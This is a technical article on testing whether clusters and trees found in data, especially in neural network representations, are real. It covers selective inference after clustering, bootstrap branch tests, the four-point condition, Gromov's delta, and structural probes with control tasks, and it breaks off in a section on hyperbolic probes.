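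### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Researchers often cluster their data and then run a standard test to see whether the clusters differ. The test will nearly always find a difference, because the clustering itself creates one. Suppose an analyst draws 100 numbers from a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and splits them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. Two groups of 50 chosen in advance would typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, so a difference of 1.6 gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵, even though all the numbers came from the same distribution.

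Holding back some data does not solve the problem. If the analyst finds the dividing point with the first 100 numbers, draws 100 new ones and sorts them into "upper" and "lower" at that point, the new groups will also differ by about 1.6. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrate both errors in simulations and propose a p-value that accounts for the clustering. It is the proportion of data sets with a difference at least as large as the observed one, among those in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. In practice, the procedure is:

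1. Cluster the data, choose two clusters and measure the distance between their means.
2. Move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, leaving everything else unchanged, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns them.
3. Calculate how likely a distance at least as large as the observed one would be if the true means were equal, counting only the distances from step 2.

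In one example, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances of 2.8 or more that could arise by chance.

The correction can be very large. Gao and colleagues clustered 600 memory T cells, all immune cells of one type, into three groups. A standard test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups, while their corrected test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. Their test can also detect real groups, as its p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷ in a mixture of three cell types. On body measurements of penguins, it correctly found no significant difference between two clusters from a single species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 for the standard test). But it missed the differences between three pairs of clusters from different species, giving p-values above 0.05.

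The method controls the false positive rate for each pair of clusters, assuming that the items are independent Gaussian draws with a known covariance. When all coordinates are independent and have the same variance, overestimating that variance keeps the test valid in large samples. Later papers that extend the method include *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023), *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024). The independence assumption is harder to satisfy for neural networks, because units in one layer are trained together and analysts may choose words by category, such as twelve birds and twelve tools, instead of sampling them at random. Even if the assumptions hold, a small p-value shows that two clusters have different means, but not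 that they belong to a hierarchy.

### Testing each split in the tree

Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, account for the effect of the clustering itself by repeating it on simulated data. Starting at the top of the dendrogram, their method fits a Gaussian to all the items, simulates perhaps 1,000 data sets of the same size from it, and clusters each with the same distance and linkage rule. It then compares the real data's top split with those in the simulations. If the real split is significantly stronger, the method tests each of the two branches the same way, with a new Gaussian fitted only to that branch's items. It stops along any branch where a split fails the test.

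One measure of a split's strength is the sum of squared distances from each item to its own group's mean, divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. Lower values indicate tighter groups. Cutting a long, thin Gaussian cloud in half gives a value of about 0.36 even though the cloud has no clusters, so the simulations are necessary.

The method also corrects for the number of tests. For an overall error rate *α*, a branch with *N*ⱼ of the *N* items needs a p-value below *α*(*N*ⱼ − 1)/(*N* − 1). With 300 items and *α* = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.05 at the top and about 0.005 for a branch with 30 items. This keeps the probability of any false split in the tree at or below 5%, provided each true cluster is Gaussian and the fitted covariance is accurate.

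Kimes and colleagues simulated data from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, with 100 runs under each of several settings, and their method produced no false positives at the top split. They then generated three groups of 50 points, with means at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The method found three clusters in 84 of 100 runs when the means were 8 standard deviations apart, and in all 100 runs when they were 12 apart.

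The test finds clusters well, but two significant splits, one below the other, are evidence of three clusters and not of nesting. The three groups here are equally far apart, so no two of them belong to a wider category. A dendrogram still has to join two of them before the third, and both of its top splits are significant. If the groups were birds, fish and tools, the tree might show "birds and fish" as a significant branch even if animals had no tendency to lie together.

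The test's Gaussian assumption can also mislead. Cutting a ring of points in half leaves about 59% of the squared spread within the halves, compared with 68% for a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud. With enough points, the test is therefore likely to falsely detect clusters in a ring. A significant result rules out a single Gaussian cloud, but it doesn't rule out a circle like the one researchers have reported for the months of the year.

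### Testing a branch against its parent

Nesting requires the items in a branch to be closer to one another than to the rest of the wider group. Bongiorno, Miccichè and Mantegna (2019), in *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation*, test this by comparing each branch's height with its parent's. Their method suits units recorded over many inputs. The distance between two units is 1 minus the correlation of their activity, and average linkage builds the tree.

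The test uses the bootstrap. The analyst creates many new sets of inputs, each as large as the original, by drawing from the original at random with repeats allowed. For each new set, the analyst recalculates the two heights while keeping the members of each group fixed. The p-value is the share of sets in which the parent's height is no greater than the branch's. The analyst then controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted branches that are false, at 5%.

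Bongiorno and colleagues illustrate the test with two trees that have the same shape and are based on 200 records. In the first, a branch joins at 0.95 and its parent at 0.96. The p-value is 0.333, so the branch is not distinct. In the second, the branch joins at 0.88 and its parent again at 0.96. The p-value is 0.003, which is good evidence for an intermediate group.

One weakness of the bootstrap is that it tests the groups on the same inputs the algorithm used to choose them. If three groups are equally far apart, noise will make one pair look closest, and average linkage will join that pair first. The bootstrap keeps this choice fixed, so its p-values will tend to be too small. The analyst can solve this problem by building the tree from one half of the inputs and comparing the heights on the other half. Splitting the items failed in the earlier example, but when the inputs are split,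 the same units appear in both halves, so nobody has to sort them into groups again. For a tree of words, the analyst can split the contexts in which each word occurs.

The p-value also depends on the number of inputs. The heights 0.95 and 0.96 were indistinguishable with 200 records, but the same difference with 20,000 independent records would give a p-value of around 0.00001. Language models can process millions of words, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and a report should include the heights as well as the p-values. Because neighbouring words in a text are not independent, resampling whole documents is safer than resampling single words.

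An older program, Pvclust, rebuilds the whole tree from each resampled data set and assesses how reliably each group reappears. Bongiorno and colleagues found their own method much faster, and note that researchers often run Pvclust without correcting for multiple tests. In the triangle simulations by Kimes and colleagues, Pvclust found the three clusters in none of 100 runs at a distance of 12, so a negative result from it is weak evidence that the data have no clusters.

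### Averaging over many trees

All of these tests start from one dendrogram. Clauset and colleagues instead define a probability model for trees and sample many of them. Their data are links between items. Every join in a tree has a probability *θ*, and two items are linked with the probability at the join where they first meet. If a join has *L* items on one side and *R* on the other, and *E* of the *LR* possible links exist, the best estimate of *θ* is *E*/(*LR*). The likelihood of the tree is the product, over all joins, of

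*θ*^*E* (1 − *θ*)^(*LR* − *E*).

Suppose four units A, B, C and D have only two links, A–B and C–D. A tree that pairs A with B and C with D has a probability of 1 at both lower joins and 0 at the top, so its likelihood is 1. A tree that pairs A with C and B with D has two of the four possible links at the top, so *θ* there is ½ and the tree's likelihood is (½)⁴ = 1/16. If all four units are linked to one another, all 15 possible trees have a likelihood of 1.

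The sampling procedure rearranges parts of the tree at random. It accepts every change that doesn't lower the likelihood, and accepts other changes with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. After many steps, the analyst builds a consensus tree from the groups that have a majority of the weight. For the four fully linked units, any given pair or triple forms a group in only 3 of the 15 trees, so the consensus has no intermediate groups. Unlike ordinary clustering, this method can return a result with no hierarchy.

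Clauset and colleagues applied the consensus-tree method to a karate-club network of 34 members and 78 friendships. The consensus tree kept the division into two factions but lost much of the finer branching in the single best tree. In a network of 115 American football teams that had played 613 games, it kept the conferences but dropped many relationships between individual teams. To use the method on a neural network, an analyst would have to turn distances into links, for instance by linking units whose correlation exceeds a threshold. The result would also depend on that threshold.

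### Task groups in language models

Two recent studies of language models use much stronger controls than the dendrogram studies in the previous section, but neither tests for nesting. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks in advance into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on evidence that these depend on different networks in the human brain.

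Each problem is paired with a version that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored each unit by multiplying the change in its activity between the two versions by the answer's sensitivity to that unit. They then compared the sets of top-scoring units, the top 0.1% for each task. Tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. None of 10,000 random reassignments of the domain labels gave as large a difference. Average-linkage clustering, cut at four groups, matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

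The tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, so the clusters might only reflect similar prompts. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity. Sentence embeddings, which are vectors designed to capture the meaning of a sentence, gave a Rand index of 0.39. Averaged word vectors gave 0.36, weighted word counts 0.12 and the input vectors of one of the six models 0.04. In a regression over all 1,035 pairs of tasks, belonging to the same domain still predicted greater overlap after controlling for each measure. The coefficient for sharing a domain was only 0.14 after controlling for sentence embeddings, the measure that best captures meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures.

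This makes prompt similarity unlikely to explain the whole result, but similarity in the answers could still contribute. For example, all nine arithmetic tasks require a number as the answer, and shared units for producing numbers could increase the tasks' overlap even if the tasks share no reasoning.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails most of the reasoning tasks. The domains differed less in GPT-2, and the difference came mainly from language, the one domain where it performs well. This suggests that the method doesn't produce the four groups regardless of the model. But GPT-2 is also trained, and it differs from the six models in size and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training as a comparison with an untrained copy of one of the six would.

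The study also has causal evidence. Replacing the activity of one task's top units with their activity on the alternative problem reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. But the separation depends on looking at the most important units. With the top 5% of units instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between domains.

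This evidence all supports four flat groups. But Han and colleagues also observe that different kinds of formal task, such as mathematics and code, share more units than mathematics and physical reasoning do, which could be part of a nested arrangement. A test of nesting would compare overlap at three levels, for example between two arithmetic tasks, between arithmetic and code, and between arithmetic and physical reasoning. Shuffling the labels "arithmetic", "logic" and "code" only among the formal tasks would then test the inner level separately.

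### Communities of attention heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They removed variation in a signal that all the heads share, then correlated the strength of the heads' outputs across a large sample of text. The Louvain algorithm then divided the heads into groups with strong internal correlations.

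They use four null models, each with 10,000 resamples:

- Scrambling the timing of each head's activity keeps its overall rhythm but removes coordination between heads.
- Rewiring the network of correlations keeps the number of connections each head has but removes the communities.
- Permuting heads within each layer keeps the layers but removes the specific connections between heads that the weights create.
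- Shuffling the known roles of heads keeps the communities but removes their match with those roles.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads come in groups of four that share some of their weights, so there is a known structure to recover. On average, 79.5% of the heads in a group fell into the same community, compared with 68.5% when heads were shuffled within layers. The difference is far too large to be chance, but most of the agreement would occur without the groups.

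For GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues compared the communities with a published circuit of 26 heads that have seven different roles in working out which person a sentence refers to. The normalized mutual information, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.37 or 0.41, depending on how they measured correlation. It was 0.05 for the same network with random weights and about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles among the 26 heads. Both trained-network scores exceed the shuffled baseline, the more demanding of the two, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.0003. Heads in the same layer correlate strongly, so if heads with the same role tend to be in neighbouring layers, some of the agreement above that baseline may reflect depth alone. Shuffling roles only among heads at similar depths would test this.

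Modularity, which measures how cleanly a network divides into communities, was 0.008 for the random-weight network and 0.176 for the trained model. Both networks used the same architecture and text, so the division into communities depends on the learned weights.

These communities are flat too. Li and colleagues ran Louvain at 16 settings, from coarse to fine, and kept only the division with the highest modularity. An analyst could use the other 15 divisions to test for nesting, as with the separate runs of Yu and colleagues. The test would measure how fully the small communities fit inside the large ones, and compare the result with those from rewired networks and networks with random weights.

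## Testing a tree against other shapes

Random data are only one alternative to a tree. Items can also lie on a ring, a line or a grid, or have attributes that cut across one another. Clustering turns each of these arrangements into a tree, often the same tree every time.

### Weekdays on a ring

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months in the same way. They took the features of a sparse autoencoder, linked any two whose directions were more similar than a set threshold, and treated features connected by a chain of links as one group. This is equivalent to cutting a single-linkage dendrogram at one height. The clustering showed which features belong together but not how they are arranged. The circles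 appeared when they rebuilt the representations from one group's features at a time and plotted them along the directions of greatest variation.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are then 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. Average linkage can pair Monday with Tuesday, Wednesday with Thursday, and Friday with Saturday, all at 0.87. It then adds Sunday to Friday and Saturday at 1.22, joins the other two pairs to each other at 1.49, and joins everything at 1.64. Sunday is as close to Monday as it is to Saturday, and the tree would fit just as well if every day moved one place round the circle, but a reader would probably see a working week and a long weekend in it.

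Weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B are not evenly spaced. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. This unevenness breaks the ties between distances, so clustering can return the same tree every time. The bootstrap test of a branch against its parent wouldn't expose the problem either, because Monday to Thursday do join at a lower height than the whole week. A lower joining height is necessary for nesting but not sufficient.

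The lowest branches of such a tree can still be accurate. Gupta and colleagues found that the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous circle. When they moved a weekday's representation around the ring at an early layer, later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Moving a representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, which is evidence against Engels and colleagues' suggestion that positions between two days might encode the time of day. In web text, context shifts the representations of all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the typical scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. A dendrogram of individual occurrences could then correctly separate the seven days,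 but its upper joins would still come from cutting a ring.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that representations of historical years form an open curve and those of places form a curved sheet, in both simple word vectors and large language models. Clustering would divide the years into eras and the places into regions even if the representations contained no such boundaries.

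They trace these shapes to the text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the time between them, and they prove that this symmetry puts the months on a circle. The circle remains even when they remove all co-occurrences of two months, because many other words are seasonal ("ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August"). Their theory explains continuous attributes but not hierarchical ones, which Nava and Wyart address in their work on co-occurrence.

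### The four-point condition

The ultrametric inequality is too strict for many real trees, because it requires all items below a join to be equally far from it. A network might place "penguin" further than "robin" from the centre of the birds and still group both as birds. Sattath and Tversky described a looser model in 1977, the additive tree, in which branches can have any length and the distance between two items is the length of the path between them.

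There is an exact test for such distances. Any four items *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* can form two pairs in three ways, which gives three sums:

- *d*(*w*, *x*) + *d*(*y*, *z*)
- *d*(*w*, *y*) + *d*(*x*, *z*)
- *d*(*w*, *z*) + *d*(*x*, *y*)

Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each split. The distances fit an additive tree if and only if the two largest sums are equal for every four items, which is called the four-point condition. To see why a tree meets this condition, suppose *w* and *x* share one branch while *y* and *z* share another. The path from *w* to *x* and the path from *y* to *z* each stay within a branch. In the other two splits, both paths cross the segment that connects the branches, so both sums exceed the sum for these two paths by twice the length of that segment.

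In a balanced tree with four tips and edges of length 1, two tips on the same branch are 2 apart, and tips on different branches are 4 apart. The three ways of splitting the tips into two pairs give total distances of 2 + 2 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8. The two largest totals are equal, so the tree satisfies the four-point condition.

Now take a wolf, a dog, a lion and a cat, described by whether each is wild or domestic and whether it is canine or feline. Let the distance between two animals be the number of attributes on which they differ:

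| Pairs | Distances | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| wolf–dog and lion–cat | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| wolf–lion and dog–cat | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| wolf–cat and dog–lion | 2 + 2 | 4 |

The two largest sums are 2 and 4, so no tree can reproduce these distances. The animals sit at the corners of a square, the smallest grid.

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree even when the data contain two distinctions that cut across each other. Suppose the difference between canine and feline counts 1.1, the difference between wild and domestic counts 1, and the two add together. Average linkage then joins the wolf to the dog and the lion to the cat at a height of 1, and all four at 1.6. The result looks like a taxonomy of canines and felines, and its main division leaves out the distinction between wild and domestic, which matters almost as much. If that distinction counted slightly more instead, the same procedure would divide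 the animals into wild and domestic. *Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) offered one remedy, a tree with marked segments for groups that overlap its branches. An analyst could keep the canine and feline branches and give the wolf and the lion a shared mark for "wild".

### Gromov's delta and delta plots

Measured distances never satisfy the condition exactly, so analysts need to measure how badly the distances violate it. For four items with sums *s*₁ ≤ *s*₂ ≤ *s*₃, Gromov's *δ* is (*s*₃ − *s*₂)/2. The *δ* of a whole data set is the largest value over all sets of four items. It is 0 for the balanced tree and 1 for the four animals.

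*δ* grows with the scale of the data. Doubling the side of a square doubles its *δ*, so ordinary space with two or more dimensions has no finite *δ*, as *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) notes. Papers therefore usually report *δ*ᵣₑₗ, which is 2*δ* divided by the largest distance in the data and lies between 0 and 1.

Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, proposed a histogram of a different score for biologists to examine before fitting a tree. The score for each set of four is (*s*₃ − *s*₂)/(*s*₃ − *s*₁), or 0 if all three sums are equal. It compares the violation with the differences among the sums instead of with the largest distance. This matters a great deal for neural networks:

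| Data | *δ*ᵣₑₗ | Mean score in a delta plot |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 0 | 0 |
| Points on a line | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf, dog, lion and cat | 1 | 1 |
| Seven evenly spaced weekdays, straight-line distances | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |

The random vectors look much more like a tree than the weekdays do when measured by *δ*ᵣₑₗ. The distances between the random vectors are nearly equal, so any violation is small compared with the largest distance. The delta plot avoids this problem because it shows whether the two largest sums are closer to each other than they would be by chance.

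Neither measure can distinguish a line from a branching tree. A line is an additive tree with no side branches, so the words "freezing", "cold", "warm" and "hot" score a perfect 0. An additive tree fitted to them would place every word along a single path. An analyst who finds a low *δ* should therefore check that the fitted tree branches before calling the structure a hierarchy.

The *delta.plot* function, documented by Paradis, returns the histogram along with the mean score for each item, which helps to locate the items that don't fit. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of items. A set of 1,000 words contains about 41 billion sets of four, so analysts have to sample them.

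### Measurements on trained networks

Most measurements of *δ* in neural networks come from researchers interested in hyperbolic space, a curved space that expands fast enough to hold large trees with little distortion. In *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019) measured *δ*ᵣₑₗ for the representations of four image collections in three trained networks. Averaged over 10 samples of 1,000 images, the values ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. For comparison, a random tree scored 0, a sample from a hyperbolic disk 0.18 and a sphere 0.97. Since the networks' values were much closer to 0 than to 1, they concluded that the image data are strongly hyperbolic.

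But 1 is the wrong upper reference point. They used straight-line distances between images, for which *δ*ᵣₑₗ cannot exceed 2 − √2, or about 0.59, the value for the corners of a square. This limit follows from Ptolemy's inequality, which relates the six distances among four points. The sphere can reach 0.97 only if distances are measured along its surface. With straight-line distances, almost any data set, including the ring of weekdays, will score closer to 0 than to 1.

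Khrulkov and colleagues also report no baseline of random vectors. A sample of 1,000 random vectors would score about 0.1 in 2,048 dimensions and about 0.2 in 500, so the image values are within or above the range expected without any hierarchy. Larger samples tend to score higher, because *δ* is determined by the four items that fit a tree worst, and a larger sample contains more sets of four. In 2,048 dimensions, 20 random vectors would score only about 0.06. A fair baseline would have as many items as the real data and the same spread of variance across directions.

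*Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) measures *δ*ᵣₑₗ in networks that label the parts of an image, finds it much closer to 0 than to 1, and likewise interprets this as strong latent hyperbolicity.

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey for language models. It measured the tokens of each prompt at every layer of ten models, sampling 2,000 sets of four tokens for each of its 818,904 measurements. It reports that middle layers are the least tree-like and that final layers are more tree-like. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median falls from about 0.995 in the middle layers to between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer, depending on the type of prompt. On programming problems, the final-layer median is 0.44 for a version of the model specialised for code and 0.68 for the base model.

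These numbers can't match the paper's definition. Yang and colleagues divide *δ*, without doubling it, by the largest distance, so no data set could score above 0.5. With the straight-line distances they use, the limit is about 0.29, and every median they tabulate exceeds it. The contrasts between layers and models may reflect something real, but until someone checks the calculation, it isn't clear that a lower value means a more tree-like layer. Their comparison with an untrained network covers only one architecture and two types of prompt.

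Dividing by the largest distance also means that one extreme vector can make a whole layer look like a tree. If a fifth item lies 100 away from each of the four animals, *δ*ᵣₑₗ drops from 1 to 0.02, although the attributes still cross.

A tree's average fit and its worst fit can also differ widely. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the four-point condition to distances between whole models, based on their outputs. As a fraction of the largest distance, the average violation is 0.015, but the largest is 0.12 to 0.16. The models therefore fit a tree almost perfectly on average, but some groups of them fit much less well. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) recommends examining the whole distribution of violations for this reason.

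### Choosing between shapes

A poor fit to a tree is more informative if another shape fits better. Psychologists compared trees with spatial models decades ago, using people's judgements of similarity. In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982) generated artificial data from either a plane or an additive tree, added noise, and fitted both models to each data set. The correct model fitted better at every noise level. They then fitted both models to about twenty real data sets, and for most of these, one model was clearly better.

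Pruzansky and colleagues also found that two properties of the distances help to distinguish a tree from a flat plane. The first is skewness. In a balanced tree with eight tips, 16 of the 28 pairs are at the largest distance, so the distribution has a long tail towards short distances. The second is the proportion of elongated triangles, which have two long sides and one short one. Both are quick to compute. A network's representations rarely lie in a plane, however, so the tree should also be compared with other shapes.

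Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The Discovery of Structural Form*, compared many shapes at once, including trees, chains, rings, grids and flat groups. A simple grammar generates the possible structures *S* of each form *F*. Their method then searches for the structure and form with the highest probability given the data *D*:

*P*(*S*, *F* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *S*) *P*(*S* | *F*) *P*(*F*).

The first factor is high when items that are close together in the structure have similar properties. The second favours structures with fewer parts, so a more complicated tree must fit the data better to score as well. The third is the prior probability of the form, which is the same for all forms.

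The method represented animal species as a tree, the votes of US Supreme Court justices as a chain, colours as a ring, and friendships among prisoners as separate groups. It therefore does not find a tree in all data. Its weakness is that it considers only forms that someone has supplied in advance (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2016).

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, brought this kind of comparison to language models. For each candidate shape, they calculated how far apart the items should be. On a circle, for example, 31 December should be next to 1 January. They then fitted a linear map from the model's representations to a three-dimensional space, matching these distances as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error on held-out examples.

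Dates fitted a circle best in most of the models, durations a line with logarithmic spacing, and cities a sphere. Shuffling the labels made the fit much worse. For durations in Llama-3.2-3B, the score for a straight line fell from 2.17 to 0.47 (higher is better). The gaps between competing shapes were often much smaller. In the same model, cities scored 2.29 for a sphere and 2.12 for the next-best shape. Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the results 500 times to rank the shapes reliably. They suggest that a model may hold several valid arrangements at once.

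The best-fitting shape also depended on the question. The dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt for questions about who did something first, but separate clusters for questions about who was born in a particular season. A claim about a concept's shape should therefore specify the prompt and the position in the text as well as the layer.

Their candidates did not include a tree. The method could test one by using path lengths in WordNet as the target distances, although a large tree would need more than three dimensions. The most useful comparison would be with a set of flat groups, in which all birds are equally far from all fish and all tools. If the tree predicted the distances between held-out words better than the flat groups did, that would be evidence for the upper levels of the hierarchy.

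## Judging probes trained to find a known tree

In clustering, an algorithm groups the items. An analyst can instead start with a known tree and train a probe, a small model that takes a network's representations as input, to reproduce that tree. This removes the linkage rule as a source of false structure. But the tree is part of the probe's training data, so a good score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network encodes.

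### The structural probe

Later studies mostly build on a method that Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They looked for parse trees, which connect the words of a sentence according to its grammar. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "chef" is one link from "was", because the chef was out of food. "Store" is four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef", although it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

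Unlike a taxonomy, a parse tree belongs to a single sentence, and it has words at its branching points as well as at its tips. But the method needs only the number of links between any two items, so it can also test for WordNet's taxonomy.

The probe is a matrix *B*. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the representations of words *i* and *j*, the squared length of *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) is the predicted number of links between them. Training adjusts *B* to make this sum over all sentences *s* as small as possible:

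∑ₛ (1/|*s*|²) ∑ᵢⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |.

Here |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the true number of links. The probe uses the same matrix for every sentence, and the network's weights stay fixed.

Squaring the length makes an exact match possible. Suppose every link in a tree has a length of 1 and its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Going from "was" to "store" then takes four perpendicular steps, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. A sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 links, so an exact copy of its tree needs *n* − 1 dimensions.

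The analyst turns the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree. The procedure links the two closest words, then the next closest pair that no chain of links connects yet, and so on until all the words are connected. Single linkage makes the same joins, so this procedure too returns a tree from any distances. The evidence is therefore the share of links that match the linguists' tree, compared with the share that a suitable baseline gets right.

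### Trained and untrained layers

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, on newspaper sentences with known parse trees. Both models are out of date, but Hewitt and Manning's baselines are still a good example of what a probe study should report.

| Representation | Correct links | Correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
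| No network: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Word vectors averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Untrained layer that combines the word vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

A chain that links each word to the next, ignoring grammar, gets almost half the links right because many English words depend on a neighbour. The untrained layer, which has random weights, gets 60%, and its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. It is the same size as ELMo's first layer and receives the same word vectors, so the 17-point gap between them is a fair estimate of what training added. The comparison includes no untrained copy of BERT, so BERT's larger lead over the untrained layer could partly come from its different design.

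The number of rows in *B*, which limits its rank, controls how flexible the probe is. Hewitt and Manning found no improvement beyond 64 or 128 rows. With 64 rows, the matrix for BERT-large has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of more than a million, so the high scores don't depend on a very large probe. Hewitt and Manning also noticed that all three models needed about the same rank, but didn't explain why. The reason may be the trees rather than the models, since 64 dimensions are enough to reproduce exactly the tree of any sentence with up to 65 words.

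### How a flexible probe can build the tree itself

If a representation preserves the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe that can recover the words and their order can learn the grammar on its own, even if the network never did.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, show how easily a probe can learn to parse by itself. They added a small recurrent layer to a structural probe, which let it combine information from different words. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence, the share of correct links rose from 20.1% to 68.4%. On BERT-base it rose only from 73.8% to 79.3%. BERT's lead over plain word vectors shrank from 54 points to 11 because the probe was now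 doing most of the parsing.

Probes are not mathematically distinct from parsers, which are programs built to find parse trees. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes the main difference as one of "researcher intent". Researchers who use a probe therefore have to show that it is too weak to produce the result on its own.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this weakness with control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. For links between words, they randomly assigned each word a rule to link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These assignments have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its output. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus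 its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for ELMo's first layer. "Parent word" is the task of finding the word on which a given word depends.

| Probe | Task | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | Part of speech | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
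| One hidden layer of 10 units | Part of speech | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Parent word | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | Parent word | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units improves part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points over the linear probe, but makes the probe much better at memorising. Cutting that layer to 10 units barely reduces accuracy and lowers the control score by 12 points. For parent words, the larger probe does slightly better on random rules than on real grammar. The paper's text gives a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe, the closest of these to a structural probe, but that figure comes from a run with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training.

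Even a restricted probe needs other baselines. On the parent-word task, an untrained layer scored 79.9 with the bilinear probe and 86.5 with the probe that had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. ELMo's trained second layer scored 84.5 with the bilinear probe. Someone who compared 86.5 with 84.5 without knowing that they came from different probes would conclude that training had made the representation worse.

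Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the check on probe accuracy in their 2026 review, but the measure depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. That gap is the method's selectivity, and it was the smallest in the study, even though the paper's other tests ranked the method as the best probe. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. Each random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and most representations make the word easy to identify. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the probe invented the result.

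### Probes in hyperbolic space

Chen and colleagues replaced the flat space of the structural probe with hyperbolic space because it has room for large trees. Their probe linearly maps representations to 64 dimensions, places them inside a ball where distances grow rapidly towards the edge, and fits squared hyperbolic distances to the number of links.

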